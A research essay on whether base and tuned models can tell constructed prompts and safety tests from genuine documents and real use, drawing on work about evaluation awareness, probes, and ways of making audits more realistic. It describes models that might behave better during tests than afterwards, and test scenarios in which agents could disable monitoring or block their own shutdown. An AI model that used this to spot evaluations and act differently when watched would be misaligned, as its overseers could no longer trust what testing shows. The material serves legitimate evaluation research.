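Choosing the top scorer from a large pool creates another problem, because its score probably overstates how natural it is. Suppose a judge's score is a candidate's true naturalness plus an error, and both follow bell curves of the same width. The best of 1,000 candidates will score about 4.6 standard deviations of true naturalness above average, but only about 2.3 of that will be real. The filter still helps in this case, but half as much as it appears to. If the judge occasionally makes very large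 errors, the top candidate may rank first mainly because of one, and another reader could spot the disguise immediately. This is why the last step chooses at random among acceptable candidates instead of taking the top scorer.

Repeatedly rewriting a prompt to raise the judge's score should make this worse. The nearest evidence comes from Sutradhar and Roger, who optimised a model rather than a prompt. They rewarded their model for acting on the tagged fact without mentioning the tag. After training, it mentioned the tag less but did slightly worse on questions that took the true fact for granted. They warn that the model may have learned to avoid mentioning the tag without believing the fact any more deeply.

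A second discriminator, trained separately and never used for selection, could check the prompts that pass the first. A 2026 method for refining test scenarios uses feedback from the target model itself, which at least avoids a mismatch between the model that screens a scenario and the model that receives it. Hubinger and colleagues doubt that any filter can hide a prompt reliably, since detecting forged text may be easier than producing it.

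### Giving the predictor less to check

Some details are beyond any forger, such as a full camera image from next year. Hubinger and colleagues suggest leaving these out, as the Marram Fen minutes did with the body that might award the grant. The predictor then averages over the possibilities:

P(next | prompt) = Σ P(detail | prompt) × P(next | prompt, detail)

The gap can still give the prompt away, especially if the missing detail is common in real documents. If 60% of real documents of a given kind contain a detail and forgers always omit it, its absence multiplies the odds of a forgery by 1/0.4, or 2.5. One such gap hardly matters, but five independent ones multiply the odds by almost 100.

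A writer can reduce this problem by choosing a genre where such details are rare. A note to a neighbour, for example, doesn't need the case numbers or citations expected in a court judgment. If only 5% of real documents contained each of the five details, leaving them all out would multiply the odds that the document is fake by just 1.3.

The other variant replaces an observation with a statement about it. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of conditioning on a classifier having labeled an image as containing a dog, without supplying an image. The user then can't make a mistake in the image itself. The textual equivalent would be a record that a classifier had labeled an article as genuine news about a flood.

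*URLs Help, Topics Guide* reports a small-scale precedent for this. Fan and colleagues trained one model on documents labelled with a classifier's rating of their educational value. Adding "Quality Score: 5" to the prompts raised the model's average score from 46.6 to 47.0, barely above the 46.7 of a model trained without labels. The ratings may have been too coarse to be informative, since the dataset had only three levels. In *Beyond URLs*, finer-grained scores let a model trained on 60 billion tokens match ordinary training on 100 billion.

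Most of these models' training documents carried a rating. In an ordinary base model's training data, classifier verdicts appear mostly in machine-learning papers and datasets, so a prompt that opens with one may suggest the machine context the writer is trying to avoid.

How much a verdict helps also depends on the classifier's accuracy. Suppose there would be 100 parodies called "The Definitive Alignment Textbook" for every real one, and a classifier accepts 90% of real textbooks and 2% of parodies. It would accept two parodies for every 0.9 real textbooks, so a predictor told that the book had passed should still expect a parody.

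## Is a carefully built prompt improbable enough to give itself away?

The Marram Fen minutes run to about 250 tokens. If a model were as uncertain about each one as about a choice among 20 equally likely tokens, it would give the whole text a probability of 1 in 20²⁵⁰, or about 1 in 10³²⁵. Real minutes of the same length are about as improbable, because there are so many ways to fill a page, so the low probability alone doesn't show that the document is fake. The useful measure is the likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the text is under each explanation. If the text had a probability of 1 in 10³²⁵ as ordinary minutes and 1 in 10³²⁸ as a query to a model, it would still be a thousand times more probable as ordinary minutes.

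Improbable events are a more serious problem. Suppose a page announces a solution to a problem that researchers have failed to solve for decades. The page can be genuine only if somebody has found the solution, but anyone could write the same announcement as a joke, a short story or a prompt. The improbability of the event therefore makes a genuine page much less likely and hardly affects the alternatives. Hubinger and colleagues warn that if an observation is unlikely enough, a model may assign a higher probability to somebody having written it as a prompt than to it having happened.

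### Adding up the cues

Suppose the odds of a machine context start at 1 to 10,000, and a draft prompt contains three independent cues that are 20, 10 and 30 times as common in machine contexts as in natural documents. Together they multiply the odds by 6,000, to 6,000 to 10,000, which is a probability of 37.5%. If the writer removes the first cue, the odds fall to 300 to 10,000, a probability of about 3%, even though two fairly strong cues remain.

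For longer lists of cues, it's easier to add logarithms than to multiply ratios. The natural logarithm of a likelihood ratio measures evidence in nats, and one nat multiplies the odds by e, or about 2.7. The three cues contribute 3.0, 2.3 and 3.4 nats, for a total of 8.7. Starting odds of 1 to 10,000 equal −9.2 nats, so the draft ends up half a nat short of even odds.

The same sum works for a whole text, one token at a time:

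log likelihood ratio = Σ log [P(tokenᵢ | earlier tokens, machine) / P(tokenᵢ | earlier tokens, natural)]

Someone who removes every obvious cue from a prompt will still choose words slightly differently from the writer of a real document. Suppose each token is, on average, about 1% more probable in a machine context than in a natural document, which amounts to 0.01 nats of evidence. Nobody would notice that difference in a single sentence, but over about 920 tokens it adds up to 9.2 nats. That is enough to turn odds of about 10,000 to 1 against a machine context into even odds. Another 460 tokens would make a machine context 100 times more likely than a natural document.

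At that rate, the Marram Fen minutes would leak 2.5 nats and raise the odds only to about 12 in 10,000. A forgery as long as the 4,600-word document that Askell and colleagues used would leak about 60 nats, enough to overwhelm any reasonable starting odds.

These sums can mislead, because cues are rarely independent. Hash marks, numbered instructions and word limits tend to come from the same habits, so the third adds little evidence after the first two. If the cue worth 30 were only three times as common in prompts once the other two were present, the draft's probability of being a prompt would be about 6% instead of 37.5%. Cues can also be stronger evidence together than their separate weights suggest. A letter dated 1954 that mentions a mobile phone is almost certainly fake, though neither detail is suspicious on its own.

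The token-by-token sum handles this correctly because each ratio takes the earlier tokens into account. For the same reason, the leak won't stay constant. Once the first page has shown that the writer likes long sentences, another long sentence adds little to the sum.

The 0.01 figure is invented, and there don't seem to be any measurements of the leak for found documents. One way to estimate it would be to fine-tune two copies of a base model, one on real minutes and one on forged minutes, and compare the probabilities they assign to new forgeries.

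### The limits of detection

Research on detecting AI-written text offers a limit on how well any reader could do, including a predictor. It relies on the total variation distance between two kinds of text:

TV = ½ Σ |P(x | machine) − P(x | natural)|

The sum covers every possible text x. TV is 0 if the two kinds of text have identical distributions and 1 if no text could belong to both. Schnell (2026) explains in *Who Wrote This?* that with equal numbers of each kind, even the best possible classifier has an error rate of ½(1 − TV).

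Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, proved a related limit:

AUROC ≤ ½ + TV − TV²/2

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a detector rates a random machine text as more suspicious than a random natural one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. With a TV of 0.1, no detector can exceed an AUROC of 0.595. An AUROC of 0.9 requires a TV of at least 0.55. Catching 90% of machine texts while wrongly flagging only 1% of natural ones requires a TV of at least 0.89.

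The proof works for any two distributions, so the limit covers forged and real minutes as well as AI and human prose. No reader can beat the limit, so it also applies to base models without extrapolating from tuned ones. However, a real model may do much worse than the limit allows.

Sadasivan and colleagues expected detection to become harder as models improved. They estimated that larger GPT-2 models produced text closer to ordinary web text. To make the estimate feasible, they sorted the model's vocabulary into five groups and compared sequences of groups, which hides most differences in wording. The best tuned models now recognise nearly all text written by assistants, so their prediction hasn't held for that text, but it might still hold for drafts written by a base model.

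Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, replied that a small TV is a problem only when the detector has little text to work with. Suppose a phrase appears in 55% of forged sentences and 45% of real ones. Checking one sentence for it gives an AUROC of 0.55, but counting it across 100 independent sentences gives about 0.92. Chakraborty and colleagues show that enough samples will separate any two distributions that differ, and that the number required grows with 1/TV². Halving the TV therefore requires about four times as much text. Dependence between sentences raises the number further.

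The experiments, mostly with older models such as GPT-2, fit the theory. In one, a simple classifier's AUROC rose from 73% to 97% when it had two passages from the same source instead of one. Paraphrasing the machine text lowered another detector's performance by about 15%, but longer passages still improved detection.

Schnell points out that the two results are compatible, since one describes distributions moving closer together and the other describes collecting more evidence about the remaining difference. A base model normally processes each prompt separately, so it can't compare 200 forged sets of minutes sent one at a time. But a prompt that surrounds a textbook with reviews, newspaper reports and endorsements, all by the same forger, provides that extra evidence because it contains many samples.

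More text can't make the best possible detector worse, but as Schnell notes, it isn't guaranteed to reduce the detector's errors to zero. For example, a writer could take a real association's unpublished minutes and change only the last item. The copied part would reveal almost nothing, however long it was, so the model would have little evidence except the writer's own few sentences.

A low total variation distance (TV) doesn't make every individual prompt safe. If nine forgeries in ten are perfect and the tenth contains an unmistakable slip, such as a leftover "[COMPANY NAME]", TV is only 0.1. A detector would then do little better than chance on average, but it would always catch the forgery with the slip.

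### Why checking can be easier than forging

Hubinger and colleagues' doubts about hiding prompts rest mainly on the idea that some things are easier to check than to produce. Their example, which they take from Christiano, is the two prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that cryptographers published as a challenge. For a small number like 8,051, finding the two prime factors takes some searching, while checking that 83 × 97 equals 8,051 takes one multiplication. With 1,000-digit primes, checking still takes a split second, but finding them is practically impossible, according to *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (2024).

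The example still holds, although the factoring record has risen. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that an Anthropic researcher used Claude and idle graphics processors to factor an 896-bit number. RSA-2048 has 2,048 bits. The status page *Is RSA broken?* listed it as unbroken on 1 December 2026 and estimates that it is about 35 billion times harder to factor. If somebody did factor it, a longer number could replace it in the argument.

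A real newspaper from 2070 might print the factors of RSA-2048. A forger today can't supply them, and any reader could expose made-up factors by multiplying them. If the forger leaves the factors out, the article may lack something a real one would contain. So there are possible future documents that nobody can forge now, even though a reader could recognise a genuine one.

This argument is weaker than it seems, because a missing detail is only weak evidence that a document is fake if real documents rarely contain that detail. If one real article in a billion prints the factors, leaving them out changes the odds by about one part in a billion. The problem is serious only for documents that readers would expect to contain something hard to produce and easy to check.

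An article announcing the factorisation of RSA-2048 is the clearest case. Others might be a paper whose main result is a short, checkable answer to an open problem, or a message with a cryptographic signature. The signed endorsements for the imaginary alignment textbook would have this problem too. An invented signature would fail a check against the signer's public key, so the forger would need the real signers to sign a false statement.

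The Marram Fen minutes contain nothing like this. A reader could check that 14 March 2019 was a Thursday, but the forger could check it just as easily. Mr Brand's 61 acres took no effort to invent, and nobody can check them. In general, a forger can choose a document whose details are either easy to get right or impossible to verify.

Checking text isn't always easier than producing it. Encrypting a page takes a moment, but there is no known practical way to tell well-encrypted text from random characters. Hubinger and colleagues accept that checking is harder for some problems, but they think that, on balance, telling real text from generated text is probably easier than generating it.

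The difference between these two abilities is called the generator-discriminator gap, and models can have it too. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) defines a model as having this gap in writing if it can pick, from several of its own drafts, one that is better than its average draft. *The Future of Facts* (2026) describes a version for facts, which resembles the difference between recalling a name and picking it from a list. It also notes that models can prefer a stronger model's answers to their own even when they can't produce answers as good.

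A predictor's ability to check something matters here if it affects the predictions, even when nobody asks for a verdict. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) shows that it can. Its example is the Hamiltonian cycle, a route through a network that visits every point once and returns to the start, which is easy to check but can be very hard to find. A model can give correct routes higher probabilities than incorrect ones even if it would almost never generate a correct route. However, the models were specifically trained to tell the two apart, so the result doesn't show that ordinary pretraining teaches a predictor to do it.

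A base model also can't do a long multiplication before it processes the next word. It might detect that the last digits of two supposed factors don't match their product, but a forger can choose numbers whose last digits do. For now, the RSA-2048 argument works better as a warning about much stronger predictors than as a description of what current ones detect.

The model's own output may be more likely than the prompt to reveal the forgery. If a forged article stops just before the factors, the model has to supply them. It will almost certainly write two wrong numbers, then continue from text that includes them. Hubinger and colleagues say there is little to worry about if a model is better at generating realistic text than at telling its own text from real text. If it is better at telling them apart, it may detect that its continuation is fake even when the prompt passed as genuine.

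### Improbable claims and AI authors

An AI author, as well as a query, can explain an improbable event. Hubinger and colleagues use chess to show how this explanation becomes more likely as AI systems improve. In 1990, an exceptionally strong game was most likely played by brilliant people, but by 2022, a strong enough game almost certainly involved a computer.

The table uses invented numbers to show how this could work for a page that announces, today, a full solution to a famous problem. The weights are the relative probabilities that each explanation would produce such a page. The last column shows the effect of adding newspaper reports and technical reviews that make a joke or story 1,000 times less likely and fit the other three explanations equally well.

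| Explanation | Weight | Probability at first | Probability with the added evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| People solved the problem | 1 | 0.8% | 5% |
| An AI wrote the solution | 10 | 8% | 47% |
| Somebody is querying a model | 10 | 8% | 47% |
| Joke or fiction | 100 | 83% | 0.5% |

The extra evidence nearly rules out the joke explanation, but most of its lost probability goes to the AI and query explanations. To make human authors likely, the writer would also need evidence against those two. Newspaper reports may not provide it, because a query can include such reports and a capable AI might fool a journalist.

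Hubinger and colleagues use this to derive a limit on what a user can safely ask for. Suppose the model assigns a probability of 1 in 100,000 to there being a powerful AI with bad aims that could arrange whatever the user describes. If the user then describes something that would otherwise have a 1 in a million chance of happening, the AI becomes ten times as likely as the ordinary explanation. No further description of the future can lower the probability of such an AI below 1 in 100,000, because the AI could have faked that evidence too.

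The calculation assumes that the AI would produce exactly the observation in the prompt. If there were only a 1 in 1,000 chance of that, the limit would drop to 1 in 100 million, and much bolder requests would be safe. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote. The right number is hard to estimate, and the limit depends on the probability the model assigns, which the user may not know.

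Trying to rule out AI authors can make the prompt more suspicious. One suggestion in the paper is to describe a disaster that stops the production of advanced chips, so that people continue their research in a world without powerful AI. This makes an AI author less likely, but the disaster is itself improbable. A model that has learned a lot about international politics might assign a particular war a far lower probability than the user does, and so give more weight to other explanations of the text.

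The model could also make a more helpful inference. Hubinger and colleagues point out that a model given unusually advanced research dated today might infer that the field has progressed faster than it actually has. In that world the research would be fairly ordinary, and the model could continue it as human work. They don't know which inference a model would make.

### How rare are prompts?

Starting odds of 1 to 10,000 assume that prompts are rare in the training data. That was reasonable when most of the web predated language models. But instruction data makes up 6.1% of Olmo 3's midtraining mix, which corresponds to odds of about 1 to 15. The table shows how much the starting odds affect the earlier results.

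| Starting odds of a machine context | After the cues of 10 and 30 | After all three cues | Tokens to reach even odds at 0.01 nats each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10,000 | 3% | 37.5% | 920 |
| 1 to 1,000 | 23% | 86% | 690 |
| 1 to 100 | 75% | 98% | 460 |
| 1 to 15 | 95% | 99.8% | 270 |

The starting odds make an enormous difference for short prompts with a few cues, but matter less for long ones, because making prompts 100 times as common only halves the number of tokens needed to reach even odds.

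The last row is probably too pessimistic for a good disguise, though. Most instruction data looks like instructions, so it barely raises the probability that a page of minutes is a prompt. Suppose 6% of the training text comes from prompts and replies, but only one in 10,000 of those prompts imitates a found document. The starting odds that a page is a disguised prompt would then be about 1 to 160,000. Adding another million ordinary chat logs would hardly change those odds, but adding a few thousand successfully disguised prompts could raise them a lot.

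Writing about prompting may also raise the probability a model assigns to a text being a disguised prompt. A model can learn from guides and research papers that people disguise prompts, even if it never sees a disguised one. Each technique that prompt writers publish therefore becomes a little less safe to use on models trained later. Nobody seems to have measured the size of this effect.

People also paste real documents into chats and ask for a summary, so a machine context can begin with genuine minutes. But those documents are usually complete and come with an instruction, which is another reason to end a forgery mid-sentence, as the Marram Fen minutes do.

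### Odd documents and added detail

Real documents are odd too, which helps forgers. Clerks misspell names, newspapers print the wrong date, and an item about a broken hasp may appear in the middle of a debate about a pipeline. Natural writing has no single standard that a forgery could fail to meet. Schnell makes this point about human prose in general, and *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026) argues that variety among writers makes it harder to judge a single text.

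Schnell recounts a 2023 experiment by Weixin Liang and colleagues on 91 English essays by non-native speakers. Seven AI-text detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61.3% of the essays. The researchers then had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary, which made the essays partly machine-written, and the rate fell to 11.6%. The detectors relied heavily on how predictable the wording was, and wording can be predictable for many reasons. Much better detectors now exist than these early ones, but a base model could make a similar mistake in either direction.

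Odd details help disguise a prompt only if real documents contain the same kind of oddity. A misspelt surname hardly suggests a forgery, because real clerks misspell names too. A chairman who asks for objections in order of seriousness is more suspicious, because that request is much more likely in a query than in a real meeting.

Adding detail is risky because a wrong detail hurts a document's credibility much more than a correct one helps it. Suppose 99% of real meeting minutes give the right weekday for their date, compared with 60% of forgeries. A correct weekday then multiplies the odds that the document is real by 1.65, while an incorrect one divides them by 40. Ten correct, independent details of this kind would raise the odds by a factor of about 150, but nine correct and one wrong would raise them by a factor of only about two.

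So a writer should add only details that they can check or that nobody can check. A real grant-awarding body, for example, has published rules that the model may represent more accurately than the writer does. Each extra sentence also adds stylistic evidence that the document isn't genuine, and the writer can't check style the way they can check that a date falls on the right weekday. A sentence is therefore worth adding only if its benefit outweighs that evidence.

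### Asking for less

A modest request is easier to hide. Another objection at a meeting needs no explanation, because objections are common there. But if the request is for a report that solves every drainage problem in the county, the prompt's writer must either explain where such a report came from or leave the model to infer it.

But a modest request also gets a modest answer. The chance of getting what the user wants is roughly the chance that the model treats the prompt as natural, multiplied by the chance that such a natural document would contain something useful:

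| Document the user asks for | Model treats it as natural | Useful if natural | Useful and natural |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes with a member's objection | 97% | 30% | 29% |
| Letter from a consulting engineer about the design | 80% | 50% | 40% |
| Report that solves every drainage problem | 20% | 90% | 18% |

With these invented figures, the engineer's letter is the best choice. The minutes are safer but less likely to contain anything the user didn't know, and the report is supposed to contain so much that the model would usually detect that it's fake. The best choice will vary with the subject and the model. A stronger model could write a better report, but it might also be better at detecting that such a report is unlikely to exist.

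Asking for more than the model can do doesn't help. If it can't solve the county's drainage problems, a prompt announcing the solution won't produce one, but will raise the probability the model assigns to the text being a query or having an AI author. Hubinger and colleagues suggest writing a series of prompts that describe increasingly unlikely situations, measuring how the results improve, and stopping when they no longer do.

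Hubinger and colleagues warn that asking for a little at a time and putting each answer into the next prompt may not get around the limit, because the improbabilities multiply. A year's worth of research that appears overnight is already hard to explain, and a second year's worth the next night is harder. If each step had a 1 in 100 chance of happening naturally, three steps would have a 1 in a million chance.

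They prefer to divide the work into separate prompts, each plausible on its own. A user could ask for the engineer's letter, a contractor's quotation and a neighbour's complaint in three unconnected documents, then combine the results by hand. But every extra prompt adds another chance of failure. If each has an independent 1% chance of making the model predict an AI author, the user should expect about one such answer in every hundred. If the chances all depend on something the model has already inferred, such as whether powerful AIs exist in the world it is predicting, nearly all the prompts may be safe or nearly all may fail together.

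## Do stronger models see through constructed contexts?

The best measurements of whether models recognise constructed text come from tuned models that have to tell tests from real use. Researchers call this ability evaluation awareness, and it worries them because a model that recognises a safety test might behave better during the test than afterwards. In a test, as in a constructed context given to a predictor, somebody has invented a situation and written it out, and a model that has read enough genuine text may notice signs that it was invented.

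The task differs in other ways. A real user's chat with an assistant is itself a machine context, so a model that correctly classifies the chat as real use has still recognised that somebody is querying a machine. Someone forging meeting minutes has to hide that fact. The tuned model is also asked a question, which is a clue that it may be being tested, and it often reasons at length before answering. A predictor gets no question and can infer where a text came from only during the computation for each next token. High scores in these experiments therefore show that the text contains the evidence and that some model can use it, but not that a base model's predictions will respond to it.

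### Asking a model what it is reading

In 2024, Laine and co-authors released the Situational Awareness Dataset, which tests language models' knowledge of themselves and their circumstances. They ran it on both base and tuned models. In one part, the model is given a short text and has to identify its source, such as a test or real use.

Needham and co-authors followed in 2025 with 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best of the nine models in the Needham study reached an AUROC of 0.83, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On transcripts of agents carrying out tasks, the best score was 0.95. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) gives the human score as about 0.92. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) reports that people scored lower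 on ordinary chats, at 0.819, and that Claude 3.5 Sonnet nearly matched them at 0.789.

Li and colleagues built a newer benchmark from 746 transcripts, 413 of tests and 333 of real use. They found that the questions Needham and co-authors had chosen, which worked well for GPT-4.1, could understate another model's ability by up to 0.08. So they wrote or adapted 20 questions and scored each of 12 models with the combination of up to five that worked best for it. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89.

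One of the 20 questions is whether the requester already seems to know what a good response would look like. That is a sign of a test but not of a disguised prompt, because the writer of a disguised prompt usually doesn't have the answer.

Whether a model classifies a transcript as a test can depend heavily on the question it is asked. Li and colleagues showed transcripts from two benchmarks of realistic work tasks to GPT-5.4. It classified at most 5% as tests when they asked about the motivation behind the interaction, but over 89% when they asked where the same transcripts came from. Both answers are defensible, since a benchmark can contain a practical task. A predictive model isn't asked either question, and either inference matters only if it helps predict the next words.

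Li and colleagues treat direct questioning as an upper limit on a model's ability to spot tests, because a model that can't spot a test when asked is unlikely to spot one unprompted. This is reasonable for a single tuned model, but less so for a base model, which may be bad at answering questions of any kind.

### Size, tuning and internal signals

Nayan and colleagues asked such questions of open models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, including base models. Of 37 models and settings, 24 beat chance on real and test chats, and the best, Qwen3-14B, scored 0.714. A tenfold increase in size raised the score by about 0.07 on average, while instruction tuning raised it by 0.05 to 0.17 within a model family, so tuning mattered more than size.

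Letting the Qwen3 models reason before answering changed their scores by less than 0.015, so at this scale a predictor's inability to reason first may be a smaller handicap than it seems. Much stronger models might gain more from reasoning, as the models that Baek and colleagues tested seemed to.

A linear probe can test whether a model distinguishes two kinds of text without asking the model. Researchers feed it pairs of contrasting texts, find the direction in its internal activity that best separates them, and check whether the same direction separates new texts. Nayan and colleagues did this for 11 pairs of base and tuned models. Using the best layer of each model, the average AUROC was about 0.72 for both groups, and the base model scored higher in seven of the pairs. This suggests that much of the information is present after pretraining, and that tuning mostly improves a model's ability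 to report the distinction. These scores are inflated, though, because the best of several dozen layers was chosen using the test data. Averaged over all layers, most probes did little better than chance.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* gives more direct evidence about base models. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) built probes from 16 pairs of prompts. In each pair, one prompt presented the model with a real user and the other with an evaluator. They tested whether the probes could separate real chats from questions in an honesty benchmark. The best layer scored above 0.7 in all six models, which had 7 to 49 billion parameters.

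They also tested the base versions of two of the six models, Olmo 3 7B and 32B. The distinction was already present in these and became clearer after the first stage of tuning. Olmo 3's base models train on some instruction data, so this doesn't show that a model trained only on documents would have learned it. The real chats and benchmark questions also differed in topic, style and length.

An internal signal need not affect the text a model writes. Heidari and colleagues had another model score each response for expressed suspicion of a test, and at least 93.9% of the responses showed none. The correlation between the probe's score and the suspicion score never exceeded 0.19, and in four of the six models it was no higher than for a random direction. But when the researchers shifted a model's internal activity towards "evaluation", its responses mentioned testing more often. This happened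 even with the Olmo base models, so the signal can influence a base model's output, though it may seldom do so on its own.

In *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025) applied probes to 15 tuned models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters and found that the signal grew with size, roughly as a power law. This is better evidence for a general increase than for a precise law, because they left out the Qwen models, which didn't follow the trend, and one of the larger Gemma models was an outlier. They also measured how far each AUROC was from 0.5 in either direction, so a probe that was consistently wrong counted as a strong signal.

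### Format or context?

Some of this apparent awareness is only recognition of what benchmarks look like. Devbunova built a set of prompts that combines benchmark-style and casual wording with both test and real purposes, so that format does not reveal purpose. On these prompts, the best model that Nayan and colleagues tested scored 0.622. The tuned version of Gemma 2 9B scored 0.508, down from 0.676 on ordinary transcripts. It correctly classified over 90% of the tests that looked like benchmarks, but it also classified nearly every real request in that format as a test.

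*Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (Singh and Chaudhary, 2026) suggests that models rely less on format as they grow, which is bad news for prompt writers because format is easy to change. Singh and Chaudhary asked six small tuned models to explain their verdicts on whether a prompt was an evaluation. In models under 5 billion parameters, over 90% of the explanations cited formatting or artificial-looking details. In models with 12 to 14 billion, that share fell to about 60%, and about 35% cited a known benchmark or the apparent purpose of the prompt.

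Singh and Chaudhary also had a model edit out the wording that triggered these verdicts. The edits reversed 56% of the "evaluation" verdicts from Gemma 3 4B but only 40.5% of those from Gemma 3 12B. The rate doesn't fall steadily with model size, since it was 46.5% for the 1B model, and a model's explanation may not reflect how it reached its answer. Still, deleting hash marks and role labels should help less with a model whose verdict also depends on the text's apparent purpose.

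### Rewriting the prompt

Early attempts to disguise tests mostly rewrote them. In 2025, researchers built an automated pipeline to rewrite scenarios from Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception. In a typical scenario, an AI agent discovers that its company's management wants something that conflicts with the agent's instructions, and the agent has a chance to disable the system monitoring it. One copy of Claude 3.7 Sonnet judged how likely each scenario was to be a test and gave its reasons, and a second copy rewrote the scenario to remove the features the first had cited.

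The judge estimated a 0.90 to 0.98 probability that the original scenarios were tests. Simple rewriting made no difference, even after three to five rounds, by which time the scenarios barely worked as tests. Combining several other strategies lowered the estimates to 0.80–0.90, while the researchers' own real prompts mostly scored 0.1 to 0.35. The judge almost always cited the moral dilemma at the centre of the scenario as the reason. When the researchers let the rewriter drop the dilemma, the judge no longer identified the scenario as a test, but the scenario no longer tested anything.

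*StealthEval* (Xiong, Bhargava and colleagues, 2025) used a probe in place of a judge. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rewrote each of 371 role-playing prompts five times, and the researchers kept the version the probe scored as most like real use. The share of prompts scoring above the probe's threshold for real use rose from 12.7% to 23.7%. Because the same probe selected and scored the rewrites, the true improvement was probably smaller.

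Their examples also show why a prompt can be convincing as a chat without being convincing as a document. In one original, a sports committee questions an athlete about a banned substance. In the rewrite, the athlete explains the situation in the first person and asks what to tell the committee. This is much more like what people type into an assistant, but much less like text a base model would treat as a found document.

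### Giving the forger real material

Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, tried supplying real material. They used Petri, an open-source auditing tool in which one model, the auditor, invents a situation and plays it out with the model under test. The auditor writes the system prompt, the tools, the user's messages and the results of every action. In these audits, it posed as a user who wanted a bug fixed and set a test that no honest fix could pass.

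To measure realism, they showed a judge model one audit transcript and one real transcript and asked which was more realistic. The realism win rate is the share of these pairs in which the judge picked the audit. A rate of 50% means the judge can't tell them apart. The real transcripts were 25 of the first author's own sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

The win rate was 4.6% across 50 standard audits and rose to 32.8% when the auditor could copy from a library of real system prompts, tool definitions and codebases. The library contained code that suited the scenarios, such as a real bug in a plotting package, but less relevant code worked almost as well.

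The researchers also read the judge's reasoning for one type of audit and counted how often it relied on four tells:

| Tell in the judge's reasoning | Effect of real material |
|---|---|
| The setting is too clean | Much less common |
| The user behaves unrealistically | Less common |
| The situation applies artificial pressure | Less common |
| Tool results contradict one another | Slightly more common |

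The last tell probably became more common because it is harder to invent command results that are consistent with a large, real codebase. Forged minutes have the same problem. The broken hasp and the unanswered letter to the insurers make the Marram Fen meeting less tidy, but each extra detail adds to what the rest of the text must not contradict.

A win rate needs some translation before it says anything about a predictor. The judge knows that one of the two transcripts is a test, so it starts from even odds. Suppose its impressions of real and constructed transcripts follow two bell curves of equal width whose centres are d standard deviations apart. Then

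win rate = Φ(−d/√2)

typical likelihood ratio = exp(d²/2)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A win rate of 4.6% gives a typical constructed transcript a likelihood ratio of about 17 in favour of a test, and 32.8% gives one of about 1.2. A factor of 17 wins most forced choices, but it would only move a predictor's odds of a machine context from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 600. This is some comfort to prompt writers, provided they make no unmistakable slip.

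### When the task gives it away

Real material hardly helped when the situation itself was suspicious. In another of Kissane and colleagues' audits, an agent learns that a newer model is about to replace it and gets a chance to block the shutdown. They compared these audits with a more varied set of real transcripts, some involving harmful requests or users in distress. Even with the library, the win rate was close to zero. Rewriting the auditor's instructions to describe a more detailed, plausible project raised it to 15.0%, and adding the library as well raised it only to 19.3%.

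In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) separate two reasons a model might suspect a test, an unconvincing environment and a task that rarely arises outside tests. To isolate the environment, they summarised real Claude Code sessions at the UK AI Security Institute and had an auditor recreate the same tasks with a system prompt and tools closely modelled on the real software. Most models did worse than chance at telling the recreations from the originals, and the best was right 62% of the time. When the same setup presented opportunities to sabotage safety research, every model judged the transcripts more test-like than real ones.

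The distinction applies to found documents. In the Marram Fen minutes, the environment is the layout, names and small talk, and the task is to record an objection to a pipeline, which is common in meeting minutes. A report that solves every drainage problem in the county could have an equally convincing environment and still fail because its task is improbable, which follows from the earlier argument about improbable events.

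For audits that tested whether a model flatters its users, Kissane and colleagues also gave the auditor many real messages from people in unusual or vulnerable situations as inspiration. The examples did not substantially improve the auditor's opening messages, which were all the judge saw of each conversation. This may be because the auditor could copy a codebase whole but had to write each message itself. If so, showing an assistant a folder of real minutes and asking for something similar may be a poor way to produce a forgery.

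### Revising every step

Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, used more computation on each of the auditor's actions. The auditor drafts an action, and a copy of the model under test explains what makes it look like an audit. The auditor then revises the action, and the copy picks the more realistic version. In the main experiment, four drafts each went through two rounds of revision and selection, and the four winning versions were then compared to choose one for the transcript.

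| Model under test, also the judge | Win rate, standard audits | Win rate, revised audits |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |

The method helped with every model, but Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 still picked out the audit in over 90% of pairs. Since the same model criticised, selected and scored the audits, part of the gain may come from fitting the audits to that model's quirks. That would matter less to a prompt writer, whose text only has to look real to one predictor, than to someone who wanted generally realistic text.

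Revision worked much better than choosing among drafts. With Sonnet 4.6, 16 rounds of criticism and revision raised the win rate from 9% to 34%, while picking the best of up to eight unrevised drafts barely improved it. New drafts from the same model tend to repeat the same faults, whereas criticism identifies a specific fault to fix in the next version. This is a reason not to rely on a screening model that only accepts or rejects prompts.

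Ahlqvist and colleagues also found that selection inflated scores. They let the auditor play out several versions of each scenario and kept the most realistic. For Sonnet 4.6, these versions had a win rate of 25.8% on the comparisons used to choose them but 17.6% on fresh ones. For Opus 4.8, the rate fell from 4.6% to 1.6%, slightly below the 2.0% for standard audits, so the apparent improvement was not real.

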